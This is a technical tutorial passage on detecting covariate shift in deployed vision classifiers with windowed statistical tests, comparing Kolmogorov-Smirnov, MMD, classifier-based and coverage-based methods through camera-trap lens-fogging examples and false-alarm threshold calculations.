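# Detecting covariate shift in deployed vision models with windowed tests: shift intensity, window length and backbone

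## Noticing that incoming images have changed

An image classifier learns from pictures labelled by people to assign each new picture one label from a fixed list. Its accuracy is dependable only while new pictures resemble the ones it learned from. One way this resemblance can fail is covariate shift, in which the pictures change but the correct label for any given picture does not. A windowed test checks for this during use by comparing the latest batch of pictures with a stored collection from a period of normal operation. It raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain.

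Camera traps photograph whatever walks past, and a classifier can name the species in each picture, but the lenses can fog. *Monitoring wild animal communities with arrays of motion sensitive camera traps* (Kays, Tilak and colleagues, 2010) describes running 20 of these cameras for a year in the rainforest on Barro Colorado Island, Panama. Only 30% of the cameras never failed. About 40% of the failures were blurry lenses, which the manufacturer traced to humidity peeling a filter away from the glass. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) describes condensation building up on cameras beside railways too. In the Panama project, people identified the animals and could see the blur, whereas a classifier returns a species name whether the picture is blurred or sharp.

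Even mild fog can make a detector miss most of its targets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested a network that finds drones in pictures, using simulated fog in the air rather than on the lens. The share of drones that the network found fell from 0.919 in clear weather to 0.382 only two steps above the lightest fog. It still located the drones it found about as accurately as before, but the others fell below its confidence threshold and were left out of the output. Confidence scores can't be relied on to reveal degraded images, because a detector can stay highly confident on a badly degraded picture, as Aher (2026) warns in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, a study of cameras in cars.

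### Three kinds of change

Write $x$ for a picture, $y$ for its correct label, $p$ for probabilities during normal operation and $q$ for probabilities later on. The joint probability of a picture and its label factors in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by which factor changes. At the camera trap they look like this:

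- Covariate shift: the mix of pictures changes, $q(x) \neq p(x)$, but the correct label for any given picture does not, so $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. The lens fogs and the pictures turn paler and softer, but a picture of an agouti (a large rodent) is still a picture of an agouti.
- Label shift: the class proportions change, $q(y) \neq p(y)$, but the pictures within each class do not, so $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$. Fruit ripens nearby and peccaries make up a larger share of the visitors. Each peccary looks as it would have looked before.
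- Concept shift: the correct label for a given picture changes, $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$, but the mix of pictures does not, so $q(x) = p(x)$. Taxonomists split one species into two, and the same picture now needs a different name.

Label shift is easy to mistake for covariate shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia classifier that labels 0.1% of patients positive for months and then, one January, 5%. The distribution of incoming X-rays, $p(x)$, has changed. But if the cause is an outbreak, $p(y \mid x)$ has changed too, since a patient with a given cough is now more likely to have pneumonia than a patient with the same cough was in August. The disease still presents in the same way, so $p(x \mid y)$ is unchanged.

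A windowed test on images responds both to changes in the class proportions (unless the classes happen to look alike) and to changes in how each class looks, because $p(x)$ is the sum of $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$ over all labels. An alarm alone therefore can't identify the cause. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that a new hospital scanner and a change in how common a disease is can alter a classifier's outputs in similar ways. The two kinds of change also occur together in real deployments. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 fixed cameras, mostly in 30-day intervals, and found pronounced shifts from one interval to the next in both the backgrounds and the mix of species.

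Tests on images alone cannot detect pure concept shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in its section *Environment and Distribution Shift*. If every cat were labeled "dog" overnight and every dog "cat", the images would be exactly the same as before.

The fogging lens fits the definition of covariate shift only roughly. Under light fog, a person can still name the animal, so the picture's label is as certain as before. Under heavy fog, a grey smear that used to indicate an empty clearing may now contain an agouti, so $p(y \mid x)$ has changed for that smear. The textbook lists slowly degrading traffic-camera lenses as an example of gradual concept shift. This matters less for monitoring than it might seem, because the useful time for an alarm is while the fog is still light.

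### Watching without labels

An operator could count the classifier's errors if someone supplied the correct label for every picture soon after it arrived, but usually nobody does. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) argues that hand-labelling cannot, even in principle, keep pace with the cameras, and reports that one conservation platform processed about four million pictures a week at its peak. At ten seconds a picture, labelling them all would take about 11,000 hours a week. Without labels, the operator has only the pictures and whatever the classifier computes from them.

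Raw pixels are hard to compare usefully because a one-megapixel picture contains at least a million numbers, most of which vary for irrelevant reasons, such as a moving leaf. On images of handwritten digits, Lipton and colleagues detected a shift more reliably from a classifier's outputs than from the images directly. A monitor therefore works on features, a much shorter list of $q$ numbers per picture, computed by a trained network called the backbone. The backbone is often the deployed classifier itself. The features may be its embedding (the vector computed just before the classification layer), its softmax outputs (the probabilities it assigns to the classes), or a single confidence score, such as the highest of those probabilities.

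The experiments repeatedly use two families of backbone. A ResNet, or residual network, passes small learned filters over the picture in successive layers. Each block of layers adds its result to its input, which makes it possible to train very deep networks. At the end, the network averages each filter's response over the whole picture, and these averages (2,048 in ResNet-50) form the embedding.

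As *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes it, a Vision Transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and puts one extra vector, the class token, in front of them. A stack of identical blocks then mixes information between the vectors, and the final state of the class token usually serves as the image's embedding.

Both convolutional networks and vision transformers can lose accuracy under shift. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three backbones on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on another with matching classes. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for ResNet-18, from 98.4% to 88.2% for ResNet-50, and from 98.8% to 91.5% for the Vision Transformer ViT-B/16. The two collections differ in many ways, so these drops cannot be attributed to any one cause.

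### The reference set, the window and the test

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2023) state the problem formally in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*. The monitor holds a reference set of $m$ unlabelled pictures (or just their features) from the distribution $P$ of normal operation. It also has a window of the $k$ most recent pictures from the deployment, which come from some distribution $Q$. The task is to decide whether $Q$ differs from $P$. Most methods follow Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton's *Failing Loudly* (2018) in reducing each picture to a few features and then running a statistical test on the two samples.

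The reference set has to cover all the normal conditions at the camera. If it holds only dry-season pictures, the first week of rain will look like a fault. It also has to stay free of abnormal images. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, built a tamper alarm for surveillance cameras. Its reference moves forward in time but excludes any frame that triggered an alarm, so a covered lens cannot come to count as normal. This rule could still miss slow fogging. Each day's frames would differ too little from the previous day's to trigger an alarm, and the reference would fog along with the lens, so a fixed reference set is safer against slow change.

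The test's null hypothesis is that nothing has changed, so $Q = P$. The test computes a statistic that grows as the window differs more from the reference set. This statistic is almost never zero, since any hundred pictures differ somewhat from any other hundred. The monitor therefore uses the p-value, which is the probability of getting a statistic at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. It raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a chosen level $\alpha$, which is then the false-alarm rate per test. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and one test a day, the monitor will raise about 18 alarms a year even if the lens stays clean.

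Power is the probability that a test raises an alarm when a given shift is present. Detection delay is the number of images that arrive between the start of the shift and the alarm. A small p-value is not the probability that the images are unchanged, and it does not measure lost accuracy. Some shifts that a test detects easily do not harm the classifier's performance.

### Why a batch reveals what one picture hides

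Other detectors, usually called out-of-distribution detectors, judge each image separately, looking for ones that are unusual in themselves. Light fog produces hardly any such images.

Suppose that one feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean pictures, and that light fog raises its mean to 0.3 (an effect size of $d = 0.3$). A detector that judges single pictures, with a 5% false alarm rate on clean ones, has to set its threshold at 1.64. Only 9% of the fogged pictures exceed that threshold, because almost all of them have values that a clean picture could easily have had.

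Averaging the feature over a window of $k = 100$ clean pictures reduces its standard deviation tenfold, to $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, so the threshold for the same 5% false-alarm rate drops to 0.16. Under light fog the average centres on 0.3, and the test raises an alarm 91% of the time. This calculation assumes a large reference set and independent pictures. Ten frames of the same agouti, taken a second apart, provide little more information than one, so for a camera trap it is better to count $k$ in animal visits.

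Almansour and Tonguz scored single aerial photographs with six out-of-distribution methods on ResNet-18. They reported AUROC, the probability that a shifted picture scores higher than a normal one, where 0.5 is chance. The values ranged from 0.71 to 0.77. To catch 95% of the shifted pictures, the methods also had to flag between 83% and 88% of the normal ones. On the same shift, one of the window tests had a consistently high detection rate with just 16 pictures. The window test almost certainly did better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because AUROC and detection rate are different measures.

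A window test can also use a single feature, by computing a score for each picture and comparing the window's average with that of the reference set. How much worse this detects shift than a test with more features seems to depend on the backbone. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tried it with the classifier's confidence as the score, on a mixture of shifts and with windows of 1,000 pictures. On ResNet-50 it reached an AUROC of 0.88, against 1.00 for a test on all the softmax outputs. On a small Vision Transformer it did as well as that test, with 0.99 against 0.98.

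Single-picture detectors work better when damage is rare and severe. If a moth on the lens shifts one picture in the window of 100 by 5 standard deviations, the window average moves by only 0.05 standard deviations. The test above then raises an alarm 13% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is wrong. A detector that flags any single value above 4 would catch that picture 84% of the time, with almost no false alarms. An operator who wants to catch both isolated obstructions and fog needs both the single-picture detector and the window test.

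### What the builder has to trade

Shift intensity, window length, false-alarm rate and delay trade off against one another. In the example, if the fog is half as strong, so that the mean rises by 0.15, power with 100 pictures falls from 91% to 44%, and it takes 400 pictures to restore it to 91%. With the original fog and 100 pictures, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% per test reduces power to 46%.

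A longer window can make up for either loss, but it takes more time to fill. On Barro Colorado Island, Kays and colleagues recorded 17,111 animal detections over 764 camera placements of about eight days each, or fewer than three a day per camera. At that rate, a window of 100 visits takes about five weeks to fill, and one of 400 takes about twenty weeks. Pooling the pictures from all 20 cameras would fill it 20 times faster, but if only one lens is fogging, the affected fraction $f$ (the share of altered pictures in the window) is 1/20 and the average moves by 0.015 instead of 0.3. Over the same number of days, pooling makes the average about 4.5 times more precise but the signal 20 times smaller, so a single bad lens is harder to detect.

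The builder makes these choices in a rough order. Once there is a reference set, the builder picks a test statistic, then a threshold that keeps false alarms tolerable over the whole deployment and not just in one test. The builder then sets the window length based on the weakest shift that would justify a trip into the forest, and estimates the delay from the window length and the rate at which pictures arrive. If the delay is too long, the builder can consider tests that accumulate evidence picture by picture and need no fixed window. The deployed classifier's backbone is the natural first source of features because it already computes them, but another network or layer may react more strongly to fog. If the builder switches to one, the window and delay must be recalculated. The builder then tests the monitor on deliberately fogged pictures before anyone relies on it.

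The last choice is how to respond when a test detects a shift. Retraining automatically on the accumulated labelled images can be risky. At 20 cameras that Jeon and colleagues examined closely, it lowered average accuracy on the following interval from 75.8% to 53.2%. Someone may need to inspect the lens before the model is retrained.

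## Computing a test statistic on a window of images

The backbone converts each image into a row of $q$ numerical features. The reference table has $m$ of these rows, and the window table has only $k$. To turn a test statistic computed from the two tables into a p-value, the monitor also needs the statistic's null distribution, which describes how large the statistic tends to be when there is no shift.

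The fog example compared the mean of one feature in the window with its mean in the reference set. This works well when the builder knows which feature will move and in which direction, but builders usually know neither. Fog could also narrow a feature's spread without moving its mean, and a test on means would miss that. Broader tests catch more kinds of change but have less power against each one. The thresholds below apply to a single test, not to a whole deployment.

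### Kolmogorov-Smirnov, one feature at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two samples of one feature. For any value $z$, let $\hat F_m(z)$ be the share of reference pictures whose feature is at most $z$, and let $\hat F_k(z)$ be the same share in the window. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$D = \sup_z \left|\hat F_k(z) - \hat F_m(z)\right|$$

The monitor sorts both samples, steps through the values in order and keeps the largest gap. Only the order of the values matters, so the null distribution is the same for every continuous feature. If the reference set is much larger than the window, the probability of a gap larger than $x$ is approximately

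$$P(D > x) \approx 2e^{-2kx^2}$$

Setting this probability equal to $\alpha$ gives a critical distance of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha)/(2k)}$, which is about 0.19 for $k = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. In a window of 50 clean images, about 25 should lie below the reference median. The test raises an alarm if 15 or fewer do, or 35 or more. For a smaller reference set, $mk/(m+k)$ replaces $k$ in the formula.

Testing each of a network's many features at 5% would make false alarms almost certain. With 1,000 features, about 50 would cross the threshold on clean pictures. The Bonferroni correction tests each of the $q$ features at $\alpha/q$, so the monitor raises an alarm if the smallest p-value is below $\alpha/q$. The probability of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which is $q \times \alpha/q = \alpha$. Rabanser and colleagues chose the correction because this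 bound holds however the features depend on one another.

The critical distance becomes $\sqrt{\ln(2q/\alpha)/(2k)}$. For a window of 50 pictures and a very large reference set, it grows like this:

| Features tested | Level per feature | Critical distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 0.42 |

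The penalty for testing many features is small because the probability of a gap falls quickly as the gap grows. Raising the critical distance from 0.19 to 0.33 makes a false alarm on any one feature a thousand times less likely. The number of features enters the formula only as a logarithm under a square root. The builder needs 144 pictures instead of 50 to bring the critical distance for 1,000 features back down to 0.19.

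The penalty still matters for weak shifts. If a feature is normally distributed and fog moves its mean by $d$ standard deviations, the largest gap between the true distributions is $2\Phi(d/2) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This gap reaches 0.19 at $d = 0.49$ and 0.33 at $d = 0.84$. Adding 999 features that do not respond to fog therefore makes the test noticeably worse, although each added feature that does respond gives the test another chance to detect the shift.

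The true gap also cannot exceed the fraction $f$ of pictures that the fog affects, however thick the fog is. With a window of 50 pictures and 1,000 features, the test will usually miss a fault that affects a fifth of the pictures and shows up in only a few features.

Features are often correlated, which makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary and puts the real false-alarm rate below $\alpha$. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a manual page for a dataset-checking library, recommends a less strict alternative for finding which features have changed. This method controls the share of false positives among the flagged features.

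Testing features one at a time cannot reveal a change in how they vary together. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, simulated 100 independent features and then raised every pairwise correlation to between 0.05 and 0.08. With about 88,000 observations, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test missed the change in 91% to 99% of runs, about as often as a test with no power would. With the same amount of data, it detected the change in every run when all 100 means shifted by 0.01 standard deviations.

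### Cramér-von Mises and other tests on single features

The Cramér-von Mises statistic adds up the squared gaps at all $m + k$ observed values, where Kolmogorov-Smirnov keeps only the largest gap:

$$T = \frac{mk}{(m+k)^2}\sum_{z}\left(\hat F_k(z) - \hat F_m(z)\right)^2$$

When nothing has changed and both samples are large, $T$ behaves like a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables, with weights $1/(\pi^2 j^2)$ for $j = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ Its mean is 1/6, and it exceeds a threshold of 0.46 in 5% of tests. A Bonferroni correction for 1,000 features raises that threshold to about 1.7.

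DataEval describes Kolmogorov-Smirnov as most sensitive to changes in the middle of a distribution. It says Cramér-von Mises has more power against changes in spread and small differences across the whole range, and recommends it for slow changes such as an ageing sensor. A lens that clouds over several months is a similar case. Both tests consist mostly of sorting and take about the same amount of computation.

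Two related tests have narrower uses. The Mann-Whitney test ranks the values from both samples together and checks whether one sample tends to rank higher. Outliers barely affect it, but it can miss a change in spread that leaves the median unchanged. The Anderson-Darling test gives extra weight to the tails, so it is more sensitive to rare extreme values, including harmless ones.

If the classifier exposes only its predicted labels, the monitor can compare class counts with a chi-squared test. For each class, it computes the count $E$ expected if the window and the reference set had the same proportions, then sums $(O - E)^2/E$ over all the observed counts $O$. For $C$ classes, the null distribution is chi-squared with $C - 1$ degrees of freedom. Labels discard a lot of information. With windows of 50 images, Rabanser and colleagues detected 12% of their simulated shifts with this test and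 47% with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the softmax outputs.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole pictures rather than separate features, so it can also respond to changes in correlation. It starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two pictures are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, where $x$ and $w$ are the feature vectors of two pictures and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth:

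$$K(x, w) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Identical pictures score 1 and very different ones score nearly 0. Let $A_{\text{ref}}$ be the average score over all pairs of different reference pictures, $A_{\text{win}}$ the average over all pairs of different window pictures, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ the average over all pairs with one picture from each set. The statistic is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = A_{\text{ref}} + A_{\text{win}} - 2A_{\text{cross}}$$

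If nothing has changed, images in the window are as similar to the reference images as the reference images are to one another, and the result is close to zero. It can be slightly negative by chance.

A bandwidth $\sigma$ that is far too small makes every image look different from every other, and one that is far too large makes them all look alike. The common "median" rule sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between pairs in the pooled sample, so that a typical pair has a kernel value of $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$. The formulas in Rabanser et al. and Bar-Shalom et al. divide the squared distance by the median distance rather than by its square, so the result depends on the scale of the features. If typical embeddings were 20 units apart, a typical pair would have a kernel value of $e^{-20}$ and the test would detect almost nothing. Squaring the median removes this dependence on scale.

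The null distribution of MMD depends on the data, so the monitor estimates it by permutation:

1. Pool the window and the reference set, and compute the kernel for every pair.
2. Shuffle the pool, call the first $k$ pictures the window, and recompute the statistic from the stored kernel values.
3. Repeat this $B$ times and count how many shuffled results are at least as large as the original. If there are $r$ of them, the p-value is $(r+1)/(B+1)$.

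With 100 permutations, the p-value cannot go below 1/101, so a monitor that tests at $\alpha = 0.001$ needs at least 999. Shuffling assumes that the images are independent, so the monitor should shuffle frames from the same animal visit as a group or use only one of them.

MMD with a Gaussian kernel can detect any difference between two distributions if it has enough images, but with few images it often does worse than separate tests on each feature. On the softmax outputs of a ten-class classifier, with windows of 50 images, MMD detected 25% of Rabanser and colleagues' simulated shifts and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests detected 47%. MMD detected 40% on features from an untrained autoencoder (a network built to compress images and reconstruct them). MMD struggles with small windows partly because, when there are many features, almost all pairs of images are about equally far apart. The kernel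 values are then nearly the same, and a shift changes their averages only slightly.

Tan and colleagues reduced the computation MMD needs by splitting the data into batches, computing the statistic for each batch and running a t-test on the results. With the same amount of computation, the batched test could use 10,000 observations and the permutation test only 100. When all 100 means moved by 0.03 standard deviations, the batched test missed 25% of the shifts and the permutation test missed 96%. This mostly shows the value of more data. Batching does not help a monitor whose window holds only 50 images, which are too few to split.

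Least-squares density difference, a close relative of MMD, directly estimates the difference between the two probability densities as a weighted sum of $L$ Gaussian bumps centred on some of the images. Let $h_l$ be the average value of bump $l$ over the reference set minus its average over the window, and let $H$ be the matrix of integrals of the products of pairs of bumps. The fitted weights are $\theta = (H + \lambda I)^{-1}h$, where $\lambda$ is a small constant that stabilises them. The statistic, $2h^\top\theta - \theta^\top H\theta$, estimates the integral of the squared difference between the densities, and its p-value again comes from permutations. It responds most to changes in regions where images are common. Because densities are hard to estimate in many dimensions, the method suits a short list of features better than a full embedding.

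### Training a classifier to tell the window from the reference set

If a classifier can tell window images from reference images better than chance, their distributions must differ. The monitor labels reference images 0 and window images 1, trains a new classifier on half of each set, and measures its accuracy on the other half, because a classifier can memorise its training images even when nothing has changed. With equal numbers of reference and window images, each guess is right with probability 1/2 under the null hypothesis, so the number of correct answers among $n$ held-out images follows a binomial distribution with mean $n/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n}/2$.

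In principle the classifier can learn any kind of difference, including a change in correlation, but a small window gives it few examples to learn from. Suppose $k = 50$, and the window is split into 25 pictures for training and 25 for testing, with 25 reference pictures added to each set. To raise an alarm at the 5% level, the classifier must classify at least 32 of the 50 test pictures correctly. Under light fog that moves one feature by 0.3 standard deviations, even the best possible classifier is right only 56% of the time, and it would reach 32 in about 16% of tests. Comparing the feature's average over all 50 window pictures with its reference average would raise an alarm 68% of the time.

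Rabanser and colleagues saw the same weakness in their trained classifier, which detected 11% of shifts with 50 pictures, 51% with 1,000 and 67% with 10,000. DataEval's version measures AUROC instead of accuracy and uses cross-validation, in which each picture is held out once. This wastes less data, but the predictions are no longer independent and the binomial distribution does not apply exactly. Some sequential tests avoid the fixed split by testing the classifier on each new picture before training it on that picture.

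Bansal, Chen and Scott (2026), in *Conformal C2ST*, get more out of a weak classifier by using the ranking of its scores instead of its right and wrong answers. Let $s$ be the classifier's score, with higher values for pictures that look more like the reference set. For each held-out window picture $j$, the monitor takes $n$ reference pictures that the classifier has not trained on, called the calibration set, and counts how many of them score lower. If $r_j$ of them do and there are no ties, the picture's conformal p-value is

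$$U_j = \frac{r_j + \xi_j}{n+1}$$

where $\xi_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, the window picture is equally likely to take any rank among the $n + 1$ pictures, so $U_j$ is uniform between 0 and 1. This is true however bad the classifier is. If the pictures have changed and the classifier has learned anything about how, the values tend to be low. With the ideal score and a large calibration set, their average is 1 minus the AUROC.

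There are two ways to combine these values:

- The "uniform" test draws a separate calibration set for each window picture, which keeps the values independent. It then uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare them with a uniform distribution. Its false-alarm rate is correct at any sample size. With 25 held-out pictures and 50 calibration pictures for each, it needs 1,250 reference pictures.
- The "multiple" test shares one calibration set among all the window pictures. It divides the gap between 1/2 and the average of the $U_j$ by an estimated standard error, and compares the result with a normal distribution. This is essentially a Mann-Whitney test on the classifier's scores, and its false-alarm rate is correct only for large samples.

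In the fog example, with a window of 25 held-out images, a test on the average rank would raise an alarm about 42% of the time, compared with 16% for a test on accuracy. Part of the improvement comes from the larger number of reference images.

Using ranks also protects a test against a badly placed decision threshold. In a simulation by Bansal and colleagues, the accuracy test quickly lost its power as the threshold moved away from its best position, but the conformal test was unaffected because the ranking did not change. When they rotated the boundary until the scores carried no information, the conformal test's power fell to 5%, its false-alarm rate. On small photographs with added blur, swirl or noise, both conformal tests beat the accuracy test at every severity.

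In their experiment with galaxy images, the advantage over the accuracy test shrank as the classifier got weaker. They used the classifier to detect biased reconstructions, and weakened it by mixing random numbers into its weights. When the weights were 80% random, the accuracy test detected the bias in 40% of runs, the multiple test in 74% and the uniform test in 86%. At 90% random, the rates were 14%, 30% and 16%. Each setting had 50 runs with samples of 2,000, so the results are weak evidence about windows of 50.

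### Coverage-based detection

Bar-Shalom and colleagues' coverage-based detection uses one number per image, the classifier's confidence $\kappa(x)$. This is 1 minus the entropy of the softmax outputs, so it is high when one class gets nearly all the probability. The coverage at a threshold $\theta$ is the share of images with confidence of at least $\theta$. If the classifier's confidence drops, coverage falls.

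The method has two algorithms. The first, selection with guaranteed coverage, runs once on the reference set. It takes a target coverage $c^*$, such as 0.5, and finds a threshold with a lower bound on its true coverage:

1. Sort the reference pictures by confidence.
2. Take the confidence of the middle picture as the threshold $\theta$, and compute the share $\hat c$ of reference pictures that reach it.
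3. Compute the bound $b$, the smallest true coverage that is still reasonably compatible with $\hat c$:

$$b = \min\left\{b' : \sum_{j=0}^{m\hat c}\binom{m}{j}b'^{\,j}(1-b')^{m-j} \le 1 - \frac{\delta}{\lceil\log_2 m\rceil}\right\}$$

4. If $b$ is at or below the target, continue in the half with lower confidence. Otherwise continue in the half with higher confidence. Stop after $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ rounds and keep the last $b$ and $\theta$.

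Dividing $\delta$ by the number of rounds ensures that all the bounds in the search hold simultaneously with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The published setting is $\delta = 0.01$.

The second algorithm begins by running the first for ten target coverages, evenly spaced from 0.1 up to but not including 1. This gives ten pairs $(b_j, \theta_j)$, which are all that the monitor has to store. For each new window, it computes the coverage $\hat c_j$ at each threshold and averages the shortfalls:

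$$V = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\max(0,\; b_j - \hat c_j)$$

$V$ is also the average of $10k$ numbers, one for each picture and threshold. The number is 0 if the window as a whole meets the bound $b_j$ for threshold $j$. Otherwise, it is $b_j - 1$ if the picture reaches the threshold and $b_j$ if it does not. The algorithm runs a one-sided t-test on these numbers and raises an alarm if the p-value is below $\alpha$.

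The method detects only falling confidence. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also describe a version with upper bounds that would detect rising confidence, but they left it out of the main method because they never saw confidence rise in their experiments. Any confidence monitor does not detect changes that leave the classifier's certainty unaffected, which avoids some pointless alarms but also misses confident mistakes.

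### Why its p-value cannot be trusted

The t-test assumes that $V$ averages zero when nothing has changed. But the bounds allow only for sampling error in the reference set, not for how much the coverage in a small window can differ from the true coverage.

The published experiments use 49,000 reference images, which puts the bound for a target coverage of 0.5 only about 0.007 below the reference coverage. In a window of 50 images, the standard error of the coverage is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/50} = 0.07$, ten times as much. An unshifted window of 50 images therefore falls below this bound about 46% of the time, and one of 1,000 images still does so about 32% of the time. A larger reference set makes this worse because it moves the bound closer to the true coverage. As the reference set grows without limit, the share of unshifted windows that fall below at least one of the ten bounds approaches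 about nine in ten. The paper illustrates the no-shift case with a single window of 1,000 images that happened to satisfy all ten.

The t-test also treats the $10k$ numbers as independent, but the thresholds are nested, so an image that fails the most lenient one fails the other nine. If some images pass and some fail at each threshold, the variance of the total is about 5.5 times what independent numbers would give. The 500 numbers from a window of 50 are then equivalent to only about 90 independent ones, and the t-test's standard error is too small by a factor of about 2.4.

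Both errors increase the number of false alarms. For a window of 50 images and 49,000 reference images, a normal approximation to the published formulas gives a false-alarm rate of at least 20% at a nominal 5%. At a nominal 0.1%, the actual rate is at least 7%, so a stricter $\alpha$ does not solve the problem. With windows of 1,000 images, the actual rate at a nominal 5% is at least 9%.

In the ImageNet experiments, coverage-based detection separated shifted from unshifted windows better than the other methods at most window lengths. Those results can still hold, because AUROC depends only on whether shifted windows score higher than unshifted ones. If every unshifted window had a p-value of 0.03 and every shifted one 0.00001, the AUROC would be 1, but a monitor with $\alpha = 0.05$ would raise an alarm on every window. The other published measures also set the threshold after the fact or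 average over all thresholds, so none of them measures the false-alarm rate at a preset $\alpha$.

The builder can keep $V$ and replace the t-test with a threshold set from data. This means computing $V$ on many windows of normal images not used to set the bounds, and choosing the value that only a share $\alpha$ of those windows exceed. Alternatively, the builder can run a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the confidence scores. Coverage is 1 minus the cumulative distribution of confidence (apart from ties), so $V$ measures much the same gaps as this test, but only at ten points and in one direction. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test has a known null distribution and also detects rising confidence.

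### Computing time

Bar-Shalom and colleagues timed the methods on ResNet-50 with windows of 10 images and a simulated reference set of one million. Coverage-based detection took about 0.0005 seconds per window, and Kolmogorov-Smirnov on the 1,000 softmax outputs took 97 seconds. Most of that difference comes from reprocessing the whole reference set for every window, which a monitor can avoid. The table shows how the work grows, excluding permutations and backbone time.

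| Statistic | Work per window | With the reference set prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramér-von Mises | $q(m\log m + k\log k)$ | $qk\log m$ |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | $q(m^2 + mk + k^2)$ | $q(mk + k^2)$ |
| Least-squares density difference | $qL(m+k) + L^3$ | $qLk$ |
| Trained classifier | Training a new classifier | No saving |
| Coverage-based detection | $k$ | Already prepared |

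For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the monitor can sort each feature's reference values once in advance. The largest gap occurs at one of the window's values, so the monitor only has to look up where those values fall in the sorted list. In the timed example, this takes about 20 comparisons for each feature of each picture, or about 200,000 for 10 pictures with 1,000 features, which a computer can do in a small fraction of a second. The sorted lists would fill about 4 gigabytes.

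The builder can also use fewer reference pictures. In most of these comparisons, sampling noise depends on $1/k + 1/m$, where $k$ is the window length and $m$ is the number of reference pictures. Once $m$ is much larger than $k$, adding more references barely reduces the noise. With a window of 10, cutting the reference set from a million to 1,000 raises the critical Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance by only 0.5%. The same applies to MMD. Bar-Shalom and colleagues capped its reference set at 1,000, while the other methods had 49,000. The cap adds about 5% to the variance at $k = 50$ but nearly doubles it at $k = 1{,}000$, so their results for long windows may understate MMD's performance.

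The speed of the test matters for a video camera that fills a window of 10 images in a third of a second. Any of these tests is easily fast enough for a camera trap that photographs three animals a day.

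## Setting the alarm threshold when the test is repeated

A threshold that suits a single test is too loose for a monitor that repeats the test. Suppose a monitor tests separate windows of 100 images at $\alpha = 0.05$, and the classifier receives 10,000 images a day. Even when nothing has changed, one window in 20 raises an alarm on average. That is five false alarms a day, and the operator will soon stop looking at them. A month contains about 3,000 windows, so limiting false alarms to an average of one a month requires testing each window at $\alpha = 1/3{,}000$.

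The right significance level depends on how fast images arrive. If a camera trap takes five weeks to collect a window of 100 images, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about once every two years. Twenty such cameras, each with its own monitor, together give a false alarm about every five weeks.

A stricter significance level reduces the test's power. In the light-fog example, a fully fogged window has a 91% chance of raising an alarm at the 5% level and a 34% chance at the 1/3,000 level.

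### Average run length

Let $T$ be the number of tests up to and including the first alarm, and let $E_\infty$ and $P_\infty$ stand for averages and probabilities when no change ever occurs. The average run length is $E_\infty[T]$. If the tests are independent and each raises a false alarm with probability $\alpha$, then

$$P_\infty(T = t) = \alpha(1-\alpha)^{t-1}, \qquad E_\infty[T] = \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

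With separate windows of $k$ images, the average run length is $k/\alpha$ images. Individual runs vary widely. A monitor with an average run length of one month has a 63% chance of a false alarm within the first month and a 3% chance on the first day, so one early false alarm does not mean the threshold is wrong.

*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026), a survey, contrasts the average run length with two stricter criteria. One limits the probability of any false alarm within a fixed period, $P_\infty(T \le H) \le \beta$. Keeping this probability at 5% over a year of 36,500 windows requires $\alpha \approx 1/710{,}000$, or an average run length of nearly 20 years. The other limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, $P_\infty(T < \infty) \le \beta$. Independent tests at a constant level cannot meet this criterion, because one will eventually raise an alarm,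 but some tests that accumulate evidence can. An average run length is enough when a false alarm only means that someone has to check a lens, but a limit on the probability over a year is easier to defend when each alarm takes a diagnostic system out of service.

### Overlapping windows

Separate windows can delay an alarm, because a shift that starts just after a window opens isn't tested for until that window fills. Many monitors therefore slide the window forward by one image and test again. Successive tests then share $k - 1$ of their $k$ window images and the whole reference set. For windows of 100 independent images, the correlation between one window average and the next is 0.99.

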